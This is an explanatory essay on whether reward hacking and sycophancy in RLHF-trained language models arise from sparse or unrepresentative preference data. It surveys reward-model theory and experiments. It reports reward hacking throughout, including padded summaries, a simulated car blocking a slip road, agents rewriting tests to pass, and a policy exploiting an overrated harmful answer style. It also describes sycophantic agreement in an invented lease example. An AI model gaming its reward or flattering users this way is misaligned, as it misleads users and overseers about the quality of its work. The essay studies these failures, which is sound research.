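# Do reward hacking and sycophancy come from sparse or unrepresentative preference data?

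## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true or false?

Developers usually finish training a chat assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare answers, fit a scoring model to the choices, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Two failures recur in models trained this way. In reward hacking, the score rises but the quality developers wanted it to measure stays the same or falls. In sycophancy, the model endorses a user's stated or implied view even when that view is inaccurate or unsound. One explanation for both is that the comparison data covered too few answers, or the wrong kinds, so the score is a poor measure of quality for any others.

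In an invented example of reward hacking, a company trains a model to summarise medicine leaflets. Its raters compared summaries of three to eight sentences, and within that range the longer ones tended to be better because they left out fewer warnings. After training, the model writes two-page summaries that repeat every warning three times. These summaries get the highest scores so far, but patients stop reading them halfway through.

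The second example, also invented, shows sycophancy. A woman tells the model that she is about to put her savings into her brother's restaurant and that the terms of the lease look excellent. She pastes in the lease, which lets the landlord double the rent after a year. The model agrees that the terms look excellent and praises her diligence.

Missing data is a plausible explanation for the leaflet case, since nobody compared a two-page summary with a short one. The restaurant case is less clear, because raters may never have seen an exchange like it, or they may have seen hundreds and liked the compliment.

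### From comparisons to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard training sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The model produced by this further training usually serves as the reference policy, which is the policy in place before reward training begins.

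Next, a person sees a prompt with two answers and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is good to check recent sources. The person preferred the longer answer. Preference data is a collection of such records, each containing the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but not the reason for the choice. This person may have cared about the name or about the courteous caveat, and a scoring model fitted to the record could learn to reward either.

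That scoring model is the reward model. It gives every answer a number, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, links the numbers to the choices. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and with a gap of 1, the better answer wins 73% of comparisons. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction, because only differences matter. The formula also implies that a few comparisons are weak evidence of which answer is better. If five people independently compare two answers whose true scores differ by 1, there is about a 12% chance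 that the majority picks the worse one.

Developers then optimise the policy. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to run freely, this process can carry the policy a long way from the answers that people compared, so developers usually subtract a penalty:

objective = average score − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

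The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is than under the reference policy. It therefore heavily penalises the new policy for often giving answers that the reference policy almost never gave. The constant τ sets the weight of this penalty, so a small τ means strong optimisation. For each prompt, the policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(score / τ), then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

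Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect without further training. The model generates N answers and the user receives the one with the highest reward-model score, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. Some developers instead use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The same question about the data applies there, because the comparisons are the same.

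### When a measure becomes a target

The true reward is the quantity designers care about, which here is how good an answer is for people. Nobody observes it directly, so the reward model's score serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this happens.

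Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the good one and the middling one 49% of the time each, and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score mixes true value with something irrelevant that the bad answer has a lot of, so the three answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. This reward model looks useful because 98% of what the model writes is good or middling, and the score ranks those two correctly. But best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, so it picks the bad one whenever it is among them, and that happens more often as N grows. The averages below follow from these numbers.

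| Answers drawn (N) | Chance of ending with the bad answer | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The score keeps rising. True value rises at first, because selection removes the middling answer, and then falls below its starting value. A KL penalty delays the fall. With these scores, τ has to drop to about 0.006 before the bad answer becomes as probable as the good one.

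The damage comes from the order of the two scores, 0.64 above 0.62. More generally, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), maximising a proxy can lead to reward hacking if an answer with low true value scores higher than the answer with the highest true value. A bad answer with a mediocre score can instead slow training, because the policy stays near it for a while and true reward stalls without any hacking. A flat curve of true reward is therefore weaker evidence of hacking than a falling one.

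### Preference, approval and welfare

"What people prefer" can mean at least three things, and these can differ. The first is preference among outcomes: the restaurant investor, if she thought it through, would prefer to keep her savings. The second is approval, which in the moment she gives to the answer that compliments her. The third is her welfare, or how her life goes, which depends on what happens when the rent doubles. Preference data mostly records approval, given while reading an answer and often by someone who will never live with the consequences.

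Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models reflect "human approval instead of human benefit". There is now some evidence that this difference matters for sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when the queries involved deception or illegality. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility. Willingness to take responsibility is only one part of welfare, but asking readers which of two answers they liked would not reveal this effect.

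Some philosophers of AI would reject even considered preference as the right target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as the basis of alignment because, among other difficulties, preferences change, some are anti-social, and behaviour is a poor guide to them.

Some definitions of sycophancy concern the user's welfare and others concern truth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra described sycophants as aiming at a person's short-term happiness regardless of long-term consequences. The most used definition since then, from Sharma and colleagues, is giving responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats the behaviour as a failure at the boundary between getting on with the user and intellectual honesty, and Ye, Ibrahim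 and colleagues call the construct fragmented in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026). The choice of definition affects what an experiment can prove. Researchers can score agreement with a false statement about chemistry against an answer key, but they have no such key for encouragement of a bad investment. A data fix that stops a model agreeing with the false statement may not stop it encouraging the investment.

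Sycophancy is reward hacking only when agreeing with the user raises the proxy reward but not the true reward. A model may also flatter because it learned from text in which people flatter one another. Casper and colleagues noted that sycophancy occurs in models before any reward training, that RLHF can amplify it, and that it was unclear how much RLHF causes it. Researchers who attribute sycophancy to preference data should therefore also measure it in the reference policy and explain only the increase.

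### How researchers have sorted these problems

In an early survey from 2023, Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF by stage (human feedback, reward model, policy). They called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They classed selecting representative raters and biases introduced by data collection as tractable. They classed as fundamental humans' inability to judge difficult work, the ease with which models can mislead them, and reward models' tendency to generalise badly even from correctly labelled examples. Sycophancy appears at three points in the survey, as pandering to raters' biases, as a way of misleading raters, and as an instance of a trained model seeking influence over people, so the survey did not settle on one cause for it.

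The surveys of 2026 look for a common explanation of reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Human objectives have many dimensions, and training compresses them into one score, so different behaviours can end up with the same score. Optimisation then moves the policy towards whichever behaviour gets that score most easily, and over time the policy and evaluator adapt to each other but keep their shared blind spots. Wang and colleagues apply this to human raters, to AI models that stand in for raters, and to automatic checks such as unit tests. They classify sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, along with padding answers with extra words. Liu and colleagues, writing for statisticians, describe reward hacking as decision-making with a misspecified model. Even a score that fits the recorded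 choices well is not guaranteed to be a good guide once a policy is trained to maximise it.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number can perfectly rank all the answers a given task requires, so compression alone does not prove that reward hacking must follow. Some of the lost information also has to matter for the ranking, and the optimiser has to be able to reach the answers where it matters. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimising through such a bottleneck.

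The hypothesis is also too broad to settle whether these failures come from sparse or unrepresentative data, because it counts two different problems as compression. Wang and colleagues explain Goodhart's law as a breakdown on answers that the evaluator's training data barely represented. They explain sycophancy by saying that raters may systematically prefer responses that affirm their views. More data might fix the first problem but would not help with the second.

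### The claim and its rivals

In its strongest form, the claim is that people judge answers well enough, but a reward model fitted to their judgements is accurate only for the kinds of prompts and answers they compared. Optimisation then moves the policy towards other kinds of answers, because that is where the undeserved high scores are. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how the reward model may have to extrapolate when a new policy finds styles, lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the data. The strong claim adds that this mechanism fully explains reward hacking and sycophancy, so both would disappear if people compared enough answers of the kinds that the optimised model gives, on the prompts that users send.

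The three-answer example shows why watching a model fail cannot confirm the claim. The bad answer could have scored 0.64 for any of four reasons, and the arithmetic is the same for all of them. The reasons differ in what would happen if someone changed the data or the strength of optimisation.

If the cause is **sparse data**, people compared the bad answer with the others too few times to estimate its score accurately, and chance pushed the estimate up. Chance makes some scores too high and others too low, but optimisation picks out the ones that are too high. More data of the same kind helps, though slowly for rare answers. If developers draw both answers of each pair from the original model, only about 39 of every 1,000 comparisons will set the bad answer against one of the others. Collecting comparisons that include the rare answer reduces the error just as much with far fewer labels.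 With more data, developers can optimise harder before true reward starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) fitted a law that predicts performance jointly from the amount of preference data and the distance from the reference policy, and the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments. We would expect a law of that form if sparse data caused much of the harm.

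Preference data can be plentiful but **unrepresentative**, meaning that the comparisons come from different prompts, answers, people or periods than those that matter. More of the same data may then not help at all, just as a straight line fitted to a million points from the left end of a curve can fit that end as well as any line can and still miss the right end. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that standard RLHF may fail to reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons, because all of them concern answers from the model as it was before reward training. Their argument depends on the assumption that the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, which seems safe for any real system. They then kept the existing labels and gave more weight to comparisons of answers that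 the current policy is likely to produce. This produced better policies than the standard method on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. Since they collected no new labels, the gain came from reweighting the comparisons rather than from adding data.

**Rater bias** occurs when people have compared the bad answer many times and preferred it. The reward model then accurately predicts a mistaken judgement, and more comparisons from the same raters only reinforce the mistake. Adding new kinds of answers does not help either if the same people judge them in the same way. Different raters, a different question, or more time and better tools might help. Raters may prefer the bad answer because of their tastes, such as a liking for agreement, or because they cannot see its fault. Stronger optimisation makes the problem worse, and the damage can begin immediately, on answers like those the raters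 have already compared.

Some rewards, called verifiable rewards, are computed by a program without preference data, for instance by running unit tests or matching a known answer. Models can hack these too. Wang and colleagues describe agents that pass a software test by rewriting the test. Preference data plays no part in such cases, and the remedy is a better check. If this hacking resembles the kind seen with learned reward models, then gaps in preference data cannot be the general cause of reward hacking, although they could still be the main cause where the reward is learned.

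| Cause | More data of the same kind | Different data | Stronger optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse data | Failure shrinks, slowly for rare answers | Shrinks faster if aimed at the thin spots | Failure grows, but sets in later as data accumulates |
| Unrepresentative data | Little change beyond a point | Failure shrinks if the new data matches the prompts, answers, people or period that matter | Failure grows as the policy leaves the covered region |
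| Rater bias | No improvement; the error becomes firmer | Helps only if the judging changes | Failure grows, including on well-covered answers |
| Rewards without preferences | No effect | No effect from preference data; better checks help | Failure grows wherever the check has a loophole |

The last column does little to tell the causes apart, because harder optimisation makes all four worse. A curve in which the score rises while quality falls is the most familiar evidence in the literature, but by itself it fits every one of them.

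A more telling test is to show the optimised answers to the original raters. If the problem is that the preference data didn't cover such answers, the raters will dislike them, just as they would have marked down the two-page leaflet summary had anyone shown it to them. If the problem is the raters' own judgment, they will still approve, and the errors will be found only by checking the answers against an outside standard. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, overly wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that humans judge poorly, and these failures point to coverage. A false answer that pleases both the reward model and the reader points to the raters.

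The causes can also combine. For example, raters may slightly prefer longer responses, and the reward model then extrapolates that preference to lengths that no rater ever saw.

The claim can also become impossible to refute if its defenders use "unrepresentative" too loosely. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer today that they might regret in a month. One could accurately say either that the raters are biased or that the data lacks their judgement from a month later. If the same people choose differently when asked again after a month, data over a longer period would have helped; if they still prefer the flattery, it would not have. The claim can therefore be tested only if its defenders say beforehand which prompts, answers, people and period would count as representative.

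Most of the controlled experiments can measure the harm from sparse or badly placed data, but not whether human raters themselves prefer wrong answers. Nobody can observe the true reward, so experimenters need a substitute, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) introduced the usual one. A large "gold" reward model stands in for the human raters and labels the data used to train a smaller proxy. The experimenters then track both scores as they optimise against the proxy. This design has produced useful findings. In that study's reinforcement learning runs, for example, a KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given distance from the starting policy but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. Aouad and colleagues also used a gold model, with 70 billion parameters, to label data for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Because the gold model both supplies the labels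 and defines the true reward, rater bias is zero by construction. Measuring that bias requires studies with an independent standard, such as questions with known answers or a record of what later happened to the people who took the advice.

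## How can a reward model that is accurate on its data still lead to a bad policy?

Developers test a reward model by counting how many choices it predicts correctly in comparisons held back from training. High accuracy on this test applies only to the kinds of answers that people compared, and the policy will move towards other kinds if the reward model scores them higher. Liu and colleagues liken the problem to selective inference in statistics, where researchers misjudge a result because they chose it for looking good.

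*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this into a definition of reward hacking with two conditions. The proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour, and a policy optimised for the proxy must achieve less true reward than the reference policy. Without the first condition, the definition would include training on objectives nobody would consider a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. The second condition provides a threshold, which is needed because almost every policy trained on a proxy falls somewhat short of perfect. In a talk, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explains that the reference policy represents the behaviour that designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or that produced the data behind it.

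The three-answer example in the previous section meets both conditions. The reference policy gives the bad answer only 2% of the time, and on its answers the score's correlation with true value is 0.88. A policy that maximises the score always gives the bad answer, which lowers average true value from 0.74 to 0.40. Best-of-16 sampling does not count as reward hacking under this definition because its average true value, though past the peak, is 0.76, which is still above the reference policy's 0.74.

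Any reward model that is accurate enough on the reference policy's answers meets the condition on correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error of its scores is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. For example, if the error is 5% of the variance, the correlation is at least 0.95. But the condition doesn't limit how far the proxy and the true reward can differ on answers that the reference policy never gives.

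The definition does not distinguish between possible causes of hacking. A reward model that has accurately learned that its raters like compliments could meet both conditions, so a case that fits the definition is not by itself evidence of missing data. Laidlaw and colleagues describe their problem as a misspecified reward function, which they contrast with a lack of coverage in training data.

### Five proxies under optimisation

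Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings, four of which have hand-written proxies. In a traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars drive among human ones. The true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political consequences. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the policy doses insulin, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it.

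The fifth setting is RLHF. The proxy is a 70-million-parameter reward model fitted to preference data, the policy is a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stands in for the true reward.

In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs, before and after optimisation. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

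| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy optimised, no penalty | Proxy optimised, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

When training did not penalize leaving the reference policy, true reward fell below its starting point every time. In the traffic experiment, an autonomous car stopped on the slip road and blocked it. Cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down for merging traffic, so average speed rose, but the cars behind the blockage never arrived. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation between speed and short commutes had been observed only in traffic without such blockages.

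A developer should expect worse results than those in the last column, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty in each setting by looking at the true reward, which real developers cannot do. For the language model, a penalty of the same type but about a third as strong left true reward at 14.05, below the reference policy's. With insulin, the best penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward itself, but in the pandemic simulator it achieved only 21%.

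Only the language model's row bears directly on preference data, and there the "true" reward is another learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too. The fall from 16.37 to 9.16 therefore measures how far the scores of a large, fallible reward model diverged from those of a small one. As a separate check, they had GPT-4o mini compare answers from the penalised and reference policies. It preferred the penalised policy's answers 53% of the time, a small gain.

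Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on true reward. If we measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the new policy's answers, minus one. The bound holds only if every answer the new policy can give was also possible under the reference policy.

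In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the good answer has a χ² of about 1. The formula guarantees that it gains at least 0.55 standard deviations, and it actually gains 1.0. A policy that always gives the bad answer makes that answer 50 times more probable, so its χ² is 49. The formula guarantees only that it loses at most 2.4 standard deviations, and it actually loses 2.2.

For tasks with many steps, it matters whether the penalty is for departing from the reference policy in single decisions or in the situations that the policy brings about. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step is close to it in each decision, but the patient's glucose still ends up far outside the healthy range. In the insulin task, penalties on single decisions gave a true reward of −73.4 at best, no improvement over the reference policy, while penalties on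 situations raised it to −47.6. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes one answer to one prompt. They expect the difference to matter once developers train models over long conversations or with tools.

### When does accuracy guarantee a good policy?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask which data would make an accurate reward model sufficient. They measure the outcome by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, as a fraction of the distance between the best and the worst:

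regret = (best true reward − policy's true reward) / (best true reward − worst true reward)

Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. In the three-answer example, the reference policy has a regret of 0.31 and best-of-100 sampling has a regret of about 0.86.

Fluri and colleagues measure a reward model's error as the average gap between its score and the true reward over the training data, divided by the true reward's range. A developer sets a tolerated error, ε, and a tolerated regret, L. The data distribution is safe if, for every reward model with an average error of at most ε, a policy that maximises the model's score has regret below L. It is unsafe if even one such reward model leads to regret of L or more, a combination of low error and high regret that they call an error-regret mismatch.

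In practice, developers fit reward models to raters' choices, not to true scores, but Fluri and colleagues show that their negative results also hold for many common training objectives. They set aside other criticisms of reward learning. Their argument does not depend on raters making mistakes, because they measure error against the true reward.

The first result is that a small enough average error makes the distribution safe if the data gives every possible answer some positive probability. An answer that makes up a share p of the data adds p times its own error to the average. If the average error is at most ε, the error on that answer is therefore at most ε/p. As ε shrinks, this limit shrinks for every answer, including rare ones, until the reward model can no longer rank a much worse answer above the best one.

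But the error may have to be extremely small. Take a single prompt and a single step, with true rewards from 0 to 1. Suppose the rarest answer style has probability one in a million and the developer tolerates a regret of 0.1. To mislead the policy that far, the reward model has to rank an answer above the best one although it is at least 0.1 worse, so its errors on those two answers must add up to at least 0.1. If all of that error falls on the rarest style, it adds only 0.1 × 0.000001, or one part in ten million, to the average. The general bound that Fluri and colleagues prove is slightly stricter, and in this one-step case it becomes

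ε < (1/√2) × (probability of the rarest answer) × L = 0.707 × 0.000001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00000007

This is about 7 in 100 million. They also show that no better bound could relax this by more than a factor of √2.

An average error of 1% would be 140,000 times too large. If error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, as is common in statistics, a developer starting from 1% would need about 20 billion times as much data of the same kind. Changing the mix of data helps far more. If people compared 1,000 styles equally often, and these were the only possible styles, each would have probability one in a thousand and the permitted error would be 1,000 times larger. But real models can write far more than 1,000 kinds of answer, and most possible paragraphs have a probability far below one in a million.

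### How a rare style can hide a large mistake

Suppose instead that the developer fixes a realistic tolerated error, ε, in advance. Fluri and colleagues prove that the data is then unsafe whenever some bad policy gives only answers that together make up less than a share ε of the data. Their example is a chatbot that receives requests such as how to build a bomb. The reward model learns from the data to score refusals highly and helpful answers poorly. But people can write a harmful answer in many styles, and some, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, will hardly ever appear in the data. A reward model could score that style highly with almost no effect on its average error, and a policy that maximises the score would then use it.

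A reward model can have a low average error and still lead to a bad policy. In a hypothetical example, one harmful style makes up 0.5% of the data. Its true reward is 0, the worst possible, while a refusal earns 1, the best possible. The reward model scores every other answer perfectly but gives the harmful style 1.1. The model's average error is 0.005 × 1.1, or 0.55%, which is under a limit of 1%. It also ranks about 99% of the pairs drawn from this data correctly, so it would do very well on held-out comparisons. Yet the policy that maximises the model's score gives the harmful answer every time and has a regret of 1.

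Collecting more examples of this one style would correct the score, but the reward model could then make the same mistake on another style. Suppose the tolerated error is 1% and there are 100 harmful styles with no answers in common. They cannot each make up more than 1% of the data, so at least one makes up 1% or less. The reward model can misjudge that style completely and stay within the tolerated error, so every possible data distribution is unsafe. In general, this happens once the number of separate bad policies reaches 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated error. Lowering the tolerated error to 0.01% raises that number to 10,000, but 20 languages, 10 formats, 10 tones and 5 spacing tricks already give 10,000 combinations.

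This last result does not contradict the encouraging one, because it holds the tolerated error fixed while the data changes. If the data includes every answer, however sparsely, lowering the error far enough would in principle ensure a safe policy, but nobody could lower it far enough for the rarest answers.

Developers can't simply check whether their data is safe, either. For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues give a set of linear inequalities that the data satisfies exactly when it is safe. But writing down the inequalities requires knowing the true reward, which is what the reward model is meant to learn.

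### Does generalisation rescue the reward model?

A single bad reward model is enough to make a data distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than this worst case, as it does elsewhere, and they say that nobody has yet determined how far such failures explain the errors people see in practice.

A reward model will probably do better than the worst case, because a neural network computes scores from features that many answers share instead of storing a separate score for each answer. If it has learned to give low scores to bomb-making instructions in English, French and Hindi, it has probably learned something about bomb-making, and it may well give a low score to the same content with emojis between the words. Spam filters are similarly useful even though they could in principle misjudge any rare type of message.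 But they do worse when spammers probe them for blind spots, and training a policy against a reward model is more like that probing than like sending ordinary mail.

Generalisation can also cause a reward model to make errors. A table of separate scores would have no entry for the two-page leaflet summary from the previous section, but a network that has learned to favour length will score it very highly. Features that usually help the network score unfamiliar answers can therefore produce errors in a consistent direction, and optimisation pushes the policy towards the overrated answers. The features that optimised models exploit in practice suggest that this is a common cause of reward hacking.

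The RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues is some evidence that generalisation is not enough to prevent reward hacking. Their proxy was a neural network trained on real preference data, and optimising it without a penalty still reduced true reward far below the reference policy's. The proxy had only 70 million parameters, and a larger network would probably generalise better. But the 8-billion-parameter model used as the true reward could also be hacked, so a hundredfold increase in size did not remove the problem.

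Theoretical results that account for how models learn also allow for bad policies. Ackermann and colleagues showed that even unlimited comparisons may not be enough, assuming a reward model that fits its data as well as it can rather than one chosen to do harm. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error of RLHF. The bound has separate terms for the limited number of prompts and sampled answers, for the mismatch between the policies that produced the preference data and the current one, and for an approximation in the KL penalty. The mismatch term remains even if a developer samples more prompts and answers during training. Because this is only an upper bound, we cannot use it to determine how much harm the mismatch does in a given system.

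Together, these results are good evidence that gaps in the data can cause reward hacking even when raters make no mistakes, but they do not show how often this happens.

### What a penalty for drifting adds

Fluri and colleagues also cover training with a penalty, which RLHF usually includes and the results described so far leave out. If the data gives every answer some probability, and the reference policy is not already the best trade-off between true reward and penalty, then a small enough average error guarantees that training lowers regret below the reference policy's level. This is weaker than a guarantee of low regret, but it rules out reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

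At the start of RLHF, the comparisons usually come from the reference policy's own answers. If for every prompt there is a bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough, a reward model can be accurate on this data and still lead to a bad policy, even with a KL penalty. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet this condition, because these models put nearly all their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

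The previous section's formula for the optimal policy contains the factor exp(score / τ), so a reward model that greatly overrates one rare answer can lead to a bad policy even if its average error is tiny. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, a worthless answer has probability one in a million, and the reward model scores everything else correctly. If τ is 0.1, the worthless answer will make up at least half of the policy's output once its score reaches 1 + 0.1 × ln(1,000,000), or about 2.4. This mistake adds only 2.4 millionths to the average error. If the penalty is ten times heavier (τ = 1), the score has to reach 14.8, but the mistake still adds only 15 millionths. As the answer gets rarer, the required score grows only logarithmically, while the answer's weight in the average error falls in proportion to its probability. A fixed penalty therefore can't make up for data that covers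 some answers too thinly.

The penalty does change how large a scoring error has to be to be dangerous. Without it, a worthless answer only has to score slightly above the best one, at 1.01 for example. With a heavy penalty, it needs a score of 14.8 when all other answers score between 0 and 1. So whether the penalty works in practice depends largely on whether reward models ever give such extreme scores.

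*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach any average score you like with no gain in true reward, while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. Heavy-tailed means that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve. For example, suppose one answer in 100 million has a score that is too high by 10,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in 2,000 raises its average score by 5, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.005 and the other 1,999 answers are no better than before.

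If errors are light-tailed, by contrast, they can raise the score of a policy close to the reference policy only a little. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on random strings and on text from a chat model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for strings that the larger model would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's usual answers, but the chat model had only about a 1 in 10⁵⁸² chance of producing it. By the formula above, with τ at 0.1, a string that rare would have to score more than 130 points above the rest for the policy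 to produce it half the time.

This is reassuring about nonsense strings, and it helps to explain why a well-chosen penalty worked for Laidlaw and colleagues' language model. But fluent bad answers are far more probable than random text, so much smaller errors can lead the policy to favour them. Two small reward models are also weak evidence about the many that developers now use. Kwa and colleagues concede that errors in practice do not seem to be independent of quality. In the three-answer example, the scores never exceed 0.64, so there are no extreme values, but the largest overestimate falls on the worst answer and strong optimisation still leads the policy to choose it.

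Another response is to train the policy for the worst case. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) assume that the true reward could be any function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and they train a policy to do well under the least favourable one. Their bound is tighter than that of Laidlaw and colleagues: for the policy that always gives the good answer in the three-answer example, it guarantees a gain of 0.70 standard deviations instead of 0.55. Their policies also had better worst-case returns in experiments across five environments. But the correlation doesn't limit how low the true reward can be for behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The worst-case reward for such behaviour can therefore be arbitrarily low, so the method gives a policy no reason to try anything new, even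 if it would be good.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) raises a related objection, that worst-case value is not always the right benchmark. If every policy does badly under some plausible reward, that reward can dominate a worst-case calculation even though the choice of policy hardly matters under it. The paper proposes comparing each policy with the best one available under the same plausible reward and keeping the difference in value small. A developer using this standard would accept some risk from unfamiliar answers when avoiding them also has a downside.

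## What goes wrong when parts of the preference data are thin?

A reward model can overrate a rare answer because that answer won a comparison by luck. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer whose true score is one point below its rival's still wins 27% of the time. A thousand comparisons would still rank the two correctly, but a single comparison has a 27% chance of ranking the worse answer higher.

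Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two ways that chance results in thin data can damage a policy. In Type I reward hacking, a poor answer with few comparisons wins by chance, and training makes it more probable. In Type II, a good answer with few comparisons loses by chance, and training makes it less probable. They study offline training, in which developers train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons. The best-known method they cover is direct preference optimisation (DPO). They assume unbiased raters, whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the true reward as the score, so all the damage comes from chance.

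### A poor answer wins by luck

In the example of Type I hacking, a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A is worth 1, while B and C are worth 0. Each of the N comparisons in the dataset is between A and C with probability 1/N, and between A and B otherwise. A therefore appears in every comparison, and C appears in one on average.

The chance that C appears exactly once is at least 1/e, or 37%, and C then has a 27% chance of beating A, so the chance that both happen is at least about 10%. A larger dataset does not bring it below that, because C's share of the comparisons shrinks as N grows.

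The best-fitting gap between A's and C's scores depends on C's share of the wins, not on the number of comparisons. If C had won 600 of 1,000 comparisons with A, the best-fitting gap would be 0.41. But C has won its only comparison with A, so raising C's score always improves the fit, however high the score already is.

To keep the example realistic, Rashidinejad and Tian cap the policy so that no answer can be more than about 2.7 times as probable as another. They also assume that training has found the right settings for A and B. The best policy under the cap gives A 57.6% of the time, for an average true value of 0.576. DPO raises the probability of C until it equals that of A, and the average is then 0.422. This loss of more than 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from one unlucky comparison.

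Here DPO still improves on the initial model, which gave each answer a third of the time. In a second version, B is also worth 1, and training makes the model worse. The initial model is already the best that the cap allows, with an average true value of 0.845. When C wins a single comparison by luck, training makes all three answers equally probable, and the average falls to 0.667.

A few more labels would solve the problem if C were the only rare answer, because the chance that a majority of comparisons favours C over A falls from 27% with one comparison to 0.7% with 25. But if there are 100 poor answers like C, each compared with A 25 times, there is about a 49% chance that a majority favours at least one of them over A, and a policy can exploit even one overrated answer.

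### A good answer loses by luck

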